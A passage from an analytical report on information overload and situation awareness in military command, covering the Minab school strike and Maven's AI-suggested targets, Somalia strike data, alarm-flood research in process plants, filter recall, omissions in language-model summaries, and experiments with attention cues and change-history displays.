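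An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to the defence secretary, the American senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what procedures analysts have for raising concerns (Kaine, 2026). The letter has had no published answer.

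The sources disagree about the age of the evidence. The New York Times put the imagery at seven years old, while CNN's sources described some of the target information, including Minab's, as ten years old. A seven-year-old image, from 2019, would already have shown the fence. If reviewers had such an image, its age does not fully explain the failure, because someone saw a fence and a separate entrance and did not ask what they were for.

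Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was among them. The Decoder reports that the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Reviewers would normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Checking 1,000 targets in that time would mean reviewing 21 to 42 an hour, day and night. The number of reviewers is not public, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

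Both target databases carried warnings that the data on Iranian targets needed updating before use. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The Pentagon was pressing Central Command for targets, so analysts first updated the data on those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They never updated the data on many lower-priority targets, including the school.

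Two other safeguards may have failed. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that in 2025 the Pentagon gutted its programme for preventing such harm, although all the top commanders it had polled wanted to keep the programme intact. The second safeguard, target vetting, is an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it.

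### Whether AI was to blame

Officials initially told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common kind of human error was more probable. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a fuller account in Semafor, based on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. According to this account, human analysts failed to notice changes in the imagery or failed to enter what they knew in the database.

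In October Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. These people said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

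The two accounts are mostly compatible. People left a wrong label in a database, Maven drew on the database, and other people acted on Maven's recommendation. Semafor reported that the site was already on an old list, but Maven could still have recommended it later. The accounts conflict over whether staff would have caught the mistake without Maven, and neither has direct evidence. Bloomberg's sources had seen more of the investigation, but they were judging other people's confidence after a disaster. Reviewers had passed the school several times over the years, so a slower, more manual process would not necessarily have caught the mistake.

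Maven might have made the old label seem more credible. An analyst is likely to doubt a database entry they know is decades old, but the same entry can look like a new finding when it appears among a day's recommendations, even though nobody has checked it. This is the circular-reporting problem again, with a database in place of the sensor. If staff skipped checks because Maven had recommended the site, that would be automation bias, but they may equally have skipped them because they had no time.

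Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error. A closer look at satellite imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times similarly proposed having software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

Such a check would have taken little effort and could well have worked. But Bloomberg's account counts against the general claim about AI, because an AI-supported system apparently had the site in its data and recommended it. A language model that summarises a database repeats the database's errors unless someone sets it up to check other sources.

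A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that software flags four of these along with 10 per cent of the rest. Staff then receive about 104 flags, of which about 4 per cent are correct. At half an hour each, checking the flags takes 52 hours, compared with 500 for checking every target. But a commander in a hurry might dismiss all the flags because most are false. The people who bypassed the databases' warnings about old data may have seen them the same way, especially if nearly every Iranian target carried one. That would explain their decision but not excuse it, because the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, as Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out after the strike.

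### The official position

By late September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission found that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. It said there were reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object.

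The Pentagon's investigator submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. Three sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen that the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). A US official disputed their interpretation and told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Later that month, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

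Central Command has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst who finds an error has to make sure somebody fixes it there. No public figures show how many errors the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise.

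### Overload, fragmentation or failed verification

The known facts about Minab fit fragmentation rather than overload in the ordinary sense, where there is too much on a screen for anyone to find the important item. The 2019 note was missing from the target database, so a reviewer with unlimited time and only that database would not have found it. At Uruzgan, similarly, one group knew something that the person deciding did not, but at Minab the gap lasted for years and lay between two pieces of software.

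The most direct cause of the strike was failed verification. Fragmentation is also not enough to explain it, because even without the note, staff could have learned from recent imagery or a public listing that the building was a school. The databases also contained a warning that someone should check. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that the data were old and went ahead. They may not have known that this particular entry was wrong, but they knew that they had not checked it.

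Time pressure helps to explain why verification failed in February. Defense One (2026) argued soon after the strike that Maven allows targeting to move faster than people can validate each step. If so, the overload created a backlog of targets to check, but the lower-priority ones went to a strike planner unchecked instead of waiting in the queue. Speeding up target production has this effect unless checking speeds up too or somebody limits how many targets go forward.

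But overload cannot explain the earlier reviews, because analysts approved the school as a target when no war was imminent and they were not under pressure to produce 1,000 targets by morning. A slower campaign might have given them another chance to find the error, but they might have missed it again. On present evidence, fragmentation created the error and failed verification let it through. Overload is a plausible reason why the last checks did not happen. A published investigation could change this ranking of causes, for example by showing that staff had time to check the school but relied on Maven instead.

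The officers who approved the strike apparently had one level 1 SA fact wrong, the identity of a building, and everything they concluded from it was also wrong. Nobody has shown that they were confused or had lost track of the battle, and they may have understood their picture of it very well, even though one part of that picture was false.

### Strikes in Somalia

In an analysis published in November 2026, Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, tried to look beyond single cases by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. It counted 64 alleged US strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

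Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find targets faster.

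The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes.

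Even a perfect comparison of deaths would not settle the effect on SA, because a well-informed officer under looser rules may accept more civilian deaths than a poorly informed one under strict rules. An attack in Syria in 2019 bears more directly on SA. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected this. The software improved perception (level 1) by finding the vehicle. It is not publicly known what the commander understood about the people inside, or whether there was time to find out.

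## Tests of filtering, ranking and summarising

Any tool that shortens what operators read could create more gaps like the one left by the unlinked note at Minab, because the reader no longer chooses what to leave out. But staff who receive more than they can read will also miss things, without anyone having chosen what to leave out.

Designers can cut the volume in four ways. Suppose that 40 reports come in about the six vehicles near the river.

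| Operation | What the software does | What the reader can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | Withholds 30 reports that it scores as irrelevant | A relevant report with a wrong score |
| Ranking | Lists all 40 by urgency | Anything below the point where time runs out, and the order of events |
| Grouping | Combines 12 sightings of the column into one entry | Differences within the group, such as the two vehicles with bridging equipment |
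| Rewriting | Turns the 40 reports into a paragraph | Details, doubts, times and sources |

Rewriting can add errors as well as drop facts, because it produces new sentences. Many tools combine several of these operations. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language-model tools for computer logs, a typical tool arranges the raw logs by time, component or severity, selects the evidence that seems important, and then writes a narrative. Engineers use such summaries to hand over between shifts. A fact can be lost at any step, and someone who reads only the narrative cannot tell that it existed or where it was lost.

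### What a good filter loses

The recall of a filter is the share of relevant items that it lets through. Suppose that 400 reports arrive in an hour, that 8 of them are relevant, and that a filter passes each relevant report with a probability of 95 per cent. If its misses are independent, the chance that it loses at least one of the 8 is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

The filter removes at least one report the operator needs in about one hour out of three. Over an eight-hour shift with 64 relevant reports, it has a 96 per cent chance of removing at least one of them.

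The operator may still be much better off with the filter. An operator who has time to read only 100 of the 400 reports, and picks them at random, will see an average of 2 relevant ones, and none in about one hour out of ten. The filter passes an average of 7.6 relevant reports. If it also passes a fifth of the 392 irrelevant ones, the operator gets about 86 reports and can read them all.

The benefit also depends on how many irrelevant reports the filter removes. A filter with the same recall that lets through two-fifths of the irrelevant reports leaves 164 to read. An operator who reads 100 of those at random will see 4.6 relevant ones on average, so much of the benefit is lost. The comparison also slightly overstates the filter's benefit, because experienced officers don't choose reports at random. They look first at reports from a sender they trust or a place they are worried about.

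The averages support using the filter, but with a 34 per cent chance of some loss, an empty screen is not proof that nothing is happening. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the filter would need a recall of about 99.4 per cent for a single hour and 99.9 per cent for the whole shift.

Misses are often correlated, because reports of one event tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, all 8 relevant reports describe the same column and the filter either passes or withholds them all. It still passes 7.6 on average, and the chance of losing at least one falls from 34 to 5 per cent. But every failure now loses all 8, which would almost never happen if misses were independent. This is probably worse for the staff, because they can still learn of the column from the other 7 reports if one is lost, but not if all 8 are.

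Conditions such as weather can also make the filter's misses correlated. Suppose recall is 99 per cent in nine hours out of ten and 59 per cent in the tenth, when there is fog. Average recall is still 95 per cent, but in the foggy hour the filter loses more than 3 of the 8 relevant reports. An enemy who worked out what the filter ignores could deliberately cause a similar drop in recall.

### Dimming tracks on a naval display

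*Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested a display that reduced clutter by dimming symbols rather than removing them. An algorithm continually assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the less threatening ones. In a simulated air-defence task, 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded airspace and responded to serious threats.

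Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25 per cent more timely with the dimmed display than with an ordinary one, and the benefit was greatest for threats towards the edges. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats. They were sensibly distrustful of the algorithm and spot-checked its assessments. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the dimmed display.

This is some of the best evidence for any design that reduces clutter, because trained people did a military task and the gain did not seem to come from accepting the algorithm's judgement. Dimming also gave busy people nothing more to read, unlike the log of changes in the frigate experiment.

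The experiment measured responses and threat judgements, but its published summary mentions no questions about what users knew. It compared dimming with no decluttering and did not test removal, so it does not show that keeping the dimmed tracks visible caused the benefit. Visibility does make spot checks easy, because an operator can check a dim symbol without first suspecting that something is missing. A harder test would include an attacking aircraft that flies like an airliner, so that the algorithm dims a real threat.

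### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have worked on the problem of excessive alarms for decades, and they have published limits on how many an operator should get. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits from the 1999 edition. In normal operation, the goal is less than one alarm every ten minutes, two are manageable, and five are probably too many. In the first ten minutes after something goes wrong, fewer than ten alarms are manageable and more than 20 are "hard to cope with". The American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar values.

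Engineers use the term "alarm flood" when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* suggests, for example, that a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The 400 reports an hour in the example above come to about 67 in ten minutes, and the 86 left after filtering come to about 14. Unlike alarms, many reports need no action, but the staff would still be over the limit after successful filtering. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that only about a third of 37 operator consoles at plants met the target for normal operation.

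The limits on alarm rates seem cautious. In tests at Louisiana State University, students using a pipeline simulator handled alarms equally fast at rates of one, two, five and ten in ten minutes, but slowed down at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* therefore recommends no more than one alarm a minute. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* reports a follow-up with 25 pipeline and refinery operators, who worked for an hour at each of several rates from 15 to 30 alarms in ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. If those are handling times, 30 alarms created about 13 minutes of work every ten minutes.

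The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. Ranking worked as intended, but when time is short it effectively removes low-ranked items, so operators may never properly examine a threat that was ranked low. These operators had no other tasks, so the safe alarm rate in a working control room is probably lower.

Grouping alarms by priority also helped the students, who did about 40 per cent better at the highest rate than with a list in order of time, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. The professionals gained less, perhaps because only 5 per cent of their alarms were high priority, compared with a third of the students'. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, 5 per cent is one or two alarms, which are not hard to find in any list. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports that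 an operator's strategy for responding to alarms can also change how well a given display design works.

### Does cutting alarms help?

Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a test of whether alarm reduction does more than lower the number of alarms. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a failed compressor in a simulator. They also had to notice that a valve shown as closed on their screens was open. About 250 alarms went off with ordinary alarms, compared with about five when the alarms adapted to the state of the plant.

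Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms, but the plant burned off about as much gas before they found the faulty valve, so there was no sign that they understood the problem sooner. Automation that cut the actions they had to take from about 120 to eight lowered both workload and the amount of gas burned. The article ends by claiming that advanced alarms and automation together cut response time, workload and burning by 35 to 70 per cent, which makes the alarms look better than the separate results do. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), the journal article on the study, adds a third alarm design and reports a significant effect of alarm management on workload and performance. Its test analysed the two outcomes together, so workload may account for much of that effect.

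The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports the most thorough experiment, in which six crews of two nuclear operators each completed 16 scenarios in a full simulator in Norway. Removing nuisance alarms, such as a low-pressure warning that is normal during start-up, cut the number of alarms by about half. Removing redundant alarms as well brought the reduction to about three-quarters. For example, a low-flow alarm is redundant when the operator has been alerted that a pump has stopped, because low flow always follows.

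Ten of the 12 operators preferred the largest cut, but it had only modest effects on performance, workload and SA, which the researchers assessed by pausing the scenarios. The researchers thought the displays were all well designed and that operators could get what they needed elsewhere in the control room. With six crews, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Operators noticed no important alarms among those the software had set aside. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they seldom looked at the list of those alarms. One operator preferred the largest cut in alarms, but said this assumed the software's logic was 100 per cent correct. That assumption is more reasonable in a power station, where engineers know what follows when a pump stops, than in a war, where people usually have to guess how two sightings are linked.

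The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, a filter that removed about half of the alarms made little difference to seven crews. In another, nine crews with a system that prioritised alarms found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios, though they were no quicker to identify the first. In a third, hiding the alarms that normally accompany a shutdown halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew to understand what is happening. Hiding normal alarms may therefore help operators to spot unusual ones but make the sequence of events harder to follow.

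Stanton, Harrison and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that alarm reduction deprives operators of information. They cite a test in which operators using a system with 80 per cent fewer alarms took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. That system also used new colour coding, so the missing alarms may not have caused these results.

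In one experiment, 45 people sorted scrolling alarm messages into targets and non-targets while also comparing rotated shapes. Messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 per cent were targets. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates, but the proportion of targets made no significant difference. Filtering normally changes both the message rate and the proportion of targets, so the result suggests that filtering helps by giving people more time per message.

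Each of the nine groups had only five people, so the experiment may have missed an effect of the proportion of targets. Participants also had to sort every message, so the experiment could not show alert fatigue.

Plants may have to cut alarms by 90% to meet the EEMUA limits. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that organisations struggle to do this while maintaining operators' SA. The experiments support cutting alarms to reduce workload, but they provide much weaker evidence that having fewer alarms improves SA.

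### Filters and dashboards in other work

Many of the other tests come from hospitals. In one study that Arnold and colleagues list, 20 intensive-care doctors each worked through eight patients' records. Reducing, filtering and better categorising the data improved their performance and eased overload. A review of 17 studies of medical dashboards reported better SA and fewer errors. But in a review of 22 studies of intensive-care displays, only 12 showed a significant improvement in a main outcome, and the review made no clear recommendation.

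Organisations can also reduce the number of messages sent. A new messaging policy and training reduced the number that staff received at 148 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities, although this reduction alone does not show that staff were better informed.

Some newer filters learn from operators' past actions. *Adaptive Information Visualization for Maritime Traffic Stream Sensor Data* (Kim and Lee, 2019) presents one designed for staff who watch ships near a harbour. It uses their work logs to learn which details to show beside each ship in a given situation. This saves experts from writing down all their rules, but it also copies the operators' mistakes. If busy operators hid a detail because they had no time for it, the software may learn that the detail is unimportant.

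Even an accurate filter can fall short if operators doubt its output. In *Information ergonomics and cognitive dissonance by AI in HUMINT/OSINT processes*, Okkonen, Hyytiäinen and colleagues studied AI tools that organise and filter intelligence from human and open sources. They warn that questioning the AI's output can add to an operator's load. They validated their work through expert assessment, which is weaker evidence than comparing what analysts knew with and without the tools.

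### What language models leave out

Language models seem to omit information from medical summaries more often than they invent it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five inventions in 147 summaries of patients' charts. The gap was much smaller in an evaluation of GPT-4, an older model, in which 47 per cent of emergency-department summaries contained omissions and 42 per cent contained inventions.

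Readers find omissions hard to catch because there is no text to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). A summary can be true in every sentence and still leave out a decision or a condition that changes its meaning. For example, "Six enemy vehicles are moving towards the river" is accurate but not much use if it leaves out the bridging equipment.

Lin and colleagues built software to look for such gaps. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included in a summary. A language model checks whether each new summary covers the 100 highest-scoring sentences. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

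In a test on 25 AI-written summaries, two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions per summary. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions in each, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. The earlier study found 46 omissions, only one for every three summaries. The two studies used different summaries and standards, and the clinicians in this test also saw an AI-written explanation of each suspected omission, which may have persuaded them. Still, the gap is so large that people who read a summary unaided probably miss many omissions.

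Like the harbour display, the detector learned from what people included in the past, so it will not identify information as missing if clinicians habitually left it out. It also checks only 100 sentences, while an average admission in the test set had nearly 600, about 220 of them labelled as important (many probably repeats). A military version would need to learn from thousands of summaries by competent staffs, and these would contain few examples of the rarest events.

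Summaries can also distort what they keep. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a list of error types for summaries of financial texts, including lost negations, muddled times, merged claims and missing qualifiers. If an analyst writes that two vehicles "may be carrying bridging equipment" and the summary drops "may be", the commander receives a guess stated as fact. The list does not show how often each error occurs.

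The test closest to a command post's work used situation reports, the dated bulletins that aid organisations issue during a disaster. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 human-written reports with 261 that language models wrote from social media posts, covering five disasters. Other language models judged how fully each report covered 15 topics, such as casualties, shelter and access. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, one judge gave the best set of machine reports 0.827 and the human reports 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other three judges scored the human reports higher.

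The machine reports looked nearly as complete but contained very different information. In the three main disasters, they reproduced 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. For every disaster, every judge also rated them worse at stating the date, the issuing organisation and its authority.

The machine reports lacked most of the official figures mainly because the posts did not contain them. Only 14 to 20 per cent of the official figures appeared anywhere in the posts, and hand checks of a sample suggest that the true share was nearer 11 per cent. The people who wrote the official reports had better sources. About 85 to 90 per cent of the figures in the machine reports could be matched to the posts, so few were invented. A commander who sees a paragraph under every expected heading may not realise that the software never received most of the facts, and improving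 the summary itself would not fix that.

### When reduction does not hide data

Operators can recover from a bad filter or summary if they can find out that something is missing and retrieve it in time. Five conditions would make this possible, though the evidence for them is uneven.

Withheld items have to stay retrievable. In the nuclear experiment, ten of the 12 operators preferred software that took less important alarms off their screens but let them call up a list, over software that showed those alarms on a separate screen. They did not want alarms deleted, because they used them to confirm that a shutdown was going as expected. These findings show only what operators preferred, and no experiment described here compared the effects of retrievable and deleted items on SA. In the same experiment, most operators stopped scrolling to off-screen alarms once workload became high. An archive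 that takes four clicks to open may therefore be no use during an attack, and dimming items in place is probably safer when there is room on the map.

Showing a count of withheld items is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested it separately. An officer learns little from "314 reports withheld" alone. A jump from 314 to 600, or a breakdown showing that most came from the east bank, might prompt the officer to check the withheld reports. The display has to be small, though, or it becomes one more thing to monitor.

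Summaries should link each statement to its source. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, found no paper showing a language-model system that fully met the standard of traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements and review by an analyst. It also found no paper that measured whether such systems improved decisions. Staff can use source links to catch invented or distorted statements, but not to find reports that the summary left out. To find those, they need links from the incoming reports to the summary, with the unused reports marked. The hospital experiment gives some support for this, because clinicians confirmed many of the omissions that the software flagged, but nobody has shown that marking unused reports helps a staff make better decisions.

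Items that conflict with other reports or are out of date should stay marked after they are grouped and rewritten, but marks would soon become useless if almost every item had one. If 11 sightings have a column heading for the river and one has it turning back, the entry should give both accounts and the time of each sighting, because the twelfth may be a mistake or the most recent. The evidence for this is indirect. People in the sensor experiment described earlier made better use of conflicting readings when they could see how uncertain each one was, and the nuclear operators wanted to know the order in which alarms had occurred.

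Finally, designers have to test recall on rare events separately. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 relevant reports, of which five involve bridging equipment. A filter that misses only those five still has a recall of 99.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that recall for bridging equipment is at least 95 per cent, testers would need 59 separate examples, and the filter would have to find every one. To show recall of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, they would need 299.

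Spot checks during operations are too slow to replace such tests. The filter in the earlier example withholds about 314 reports an hour, of which 0.4 are relevant on average. An officer who read ten of them at random every hour would find a relevant one about once every 78 hours. Planting reports of known importance and checking whether they get through would be quicker. Exercise planners are well placed to do this because they write the events in advance and could include rare cases.

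## Tests of attention cues and explanatory displays

Filters and summaries reduce an operator's load by removing material, sometimes including important reports. Other designs keep everything on the screen and help the operator use it. They can point out an event the operator has missed, list recent changes, temporarily take over another task, or explain a recommendation. Most of these aids add something to the display, so they can also increase the operator's load.

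### Cues that depend on gaze

If a cue appears for every event, operators soon have another stream of alerts to handle. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a tool that shows a cue only to someone who seems to have missed the event. Twenty-five students, most in officer training, each played a mission commander protecting a convoy in hostile territory. Three large displays and a touchscreen table showed the map, the state of the drones and incoming messages. Simulated crews flew the drones to look for missiles, while the participant decided when to stop the convoy, change its route or move a drone.

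An eye tracker in front of the main map followed each participant's gaze. When something critical happened, such as the loss of a drone, the tool showed a cue only if the participant had not looked at the relevant part of the display within 3 seconds. The cue was a message below the map, a status box that turned red, or a red box that blinked on the timeline.

Each participant did one trial with the tool and one without it. Twice in each trial, the experimenters took participants away to work on a different map problem, then brought them back when they had to make a decision about the convoy. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with 50 per cent based on the convoy's remaining "health", 35 per cent on speed, and 15 per cent on reporting air strikes that came too late.

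Participants scored higher with the cues (p = .013). Jei and colleagues give no effect size for this, but their test result, F(1, 22.85) = 7.19, allows a rough calculation:

partial η² = 7.19/(7.19 + 22.85) ≈ 0.24.

The cues therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in scores that the other factors leave unexplained, which is a large effect by the usual conventions. Only 23 people had complete data, so the true proportion could be much smaller. The proportion also does not show how many points the cues added to scores.

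The improvement appeared only among participants who did the no-cue trial first (p < .001). Those who started with cues did about equally well in both trials (p = .770). Jei and colleagues suggest that the tool may help people who already know the task more than it helps novices.

A simpler explanation is that cues and practice both raise scores. Suppose people score 60 on a first trial without cues, cues add 10 points, and practice adds 10 points to the second trial. Those who start without cues and then get them go from 60 to 80. Those who start with cues score 70 both times, because practice makes up for losing the cues. On this reading, cues help novices too, by about as much as one trial's practice. A study that gave one group cues throughout and another group none would help show whether this explanation is right.

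The experiment did not measure situation awareness (SA). The researchers recorded scores, gaze and decision times, and interviewed participants afterwards. One participant said the messages "made me feel a little more secure and aware", but the researchers did not test what participants knew by asking them questions about the convoy or the threats. A higher score may mean that participants knew more, or only that a red box prompted the right action.

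Participants did not make their first decision after an interruption significantly faster with the cues. For decisions with several possible actions, the median time was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without. For decisions with only one possible action, it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without.

With cues, participants spent less time looking at the bar that showed the convoy's health, a median total of 13 seconds compared with 19 without cues (p = .046, r = .41), and each look was shorter (p = .012, r = .52). These were the only significant results among 16 gaze comparisons, and neither would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Better performance may also explain both differences, since a convoy in good health needs less checking.

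In the interviews, 22 of the 25 participants (88 per cent) reported not noticing the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool was unobtrusive, and nobody complained of annoyance, but the failure to notice the cues makes the higher scores harder to explain. People may have acted on a message without remembering it as anything special, since messages are an ordinary part of such a display. The researchers also suggest that the cues may have influenced participants unconsciously, which their experiment could not test. Those who did remember the messages described using them sensibly. One said that after reading that a drone had been destroyed, they checked whether it had been covering a critical area.

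### Adding sound

*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, June 2026), a follow-up study, compared visual cues alone with visual cues accompanied by a beep and a spoken message, because a commander facing another screen cannot see a blinking box. Thirty-five students did one trial with each. There was no trial without cues, so the study cannot confirm that visual cues are better than no cues.

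Adding sound predicted a score 8.84 points higher (p = .049). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 17.6 points, so the benefit could be substantial or negligible. The researchers also used an automatic procedure to choose the variables in their statistical model, which tends to make p-values too small.

Participants noticed 64.3 per cent of major events without prompting in the trials with sound, compared with 45.8 per cent in the trials without it (p = .003), and the sounds may have made them more alert in general. But the tool gave cues equally often in both, because this version also gave a cue when someone saw an event and did not act. Since participants noticed more events but did not act sooner, the researchers conclude that a tool should also suggest what to do. Such suggestions would bring back the problem of checking recommendations.

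Participants rated their SA on the SART form after each trial, but the paper does not report the ratings.

The study also aimed to find out which ways of scanning the display go with good performance. It used recurrence analysis, which takes into account the order in which people look at different areas, whereas most eye-tracking studies only add up how long they look at each one. The researchers divided the map display into 21 areas, recorded which one a participant was looking at from moment to moment, and found every pair of moments when the gaze was in the same area.

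Recurrence analysis distinguishes a commander who looks at areas A, B and C in the order ABCABC from one who looks at them in the order ABCACB. Because each commander looks at every area twice, time totals would not show this difference.

| Measure | Meaning | ABCABC | ABCACB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | Share of all pairs of looks that match | 3 of 15, or 20% | 3 of 15, or 20% |
| Determinism | Share of matches that belong to a repeated sequence | 100% | 0% |
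| Average line length | Typical length of a repeated sequence | 3 looks | No repeated sequence |
| Entropy | How much the lengths of repeated sequences vary | 0 (only one length) | No repeated sequence |

Participants scored higher when their repeated sequences were short and varied in length. Jei and colleagues also report that scores were highest at moderate levels of recurrence rate and of determinism, though for determinism this held only in the first trial. They conclude that good commanders have scanning routines but readily depart from them, and recommend teaching people to scan this way.

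The inverted U does not show that average values are ideal, because the model includes the square of each of these two measures but not the measure itself, which forces the best score to fall exactly at the average. The data do suggest that people with extreme values did worse. Line length and entropy also come from the same repeated sequences, so they probably overlap too much for the model to separate their effects reliably. The results are also correlations, so poor performance may explain the extreme values. For example, a commander may stare at the same two areas because they are already losing the convoy.

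### Catching up after an interruption

An officer who comes back from a briefing needs to know what has changed, but most displays show only the current situation. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe CHEX (Change History Explicit), a table that logs the time and type of each change to an aircraft. Users can sort the rows, and selecting one highlights the aircraft on the map.

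In the first experiment, undergraduates watched a simulated airspace for threatening changes. With an ordinary display, they correctly identified only 34 per cent of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26 per cent after they tried it. A plain list of changes helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further, perhaps because every circle looked the same. In a crowded airspace of 40 aircraft, people with CHEX identified changes 80 per cent faster than people with the ordinary display and 40 per cent faster than people with the circles.

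In the follow-up, *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes gave 35 people one of five displays and blanked their screens five times in each 15-minute scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes. Some could then use instant replay to watch what they had missed at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took 6 seconds.

People using CHEX missed no changes and took an average of 10 seconds to report one that had happened while the screen was blank. This was 57 per cent faster than the 23 seconds with the ordinary display, while people using the basic replay took 32 seconds. Replay was worse than no aid because it used up time and the changes were just as hard to spot at high speed. Participants still used it more than 30 times in every scenario, so a command that chose a tool by asking its officers which they liked might well have picked the replay.

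Another group saw small red triangles on aircraft that had changed. They missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because the triangles showed only that something had changed and participants had to guess what. CHEX also showed what had changed. Only seven people used each display, so small differences between the aids are uncertain, but the advantage of CHEX was large.

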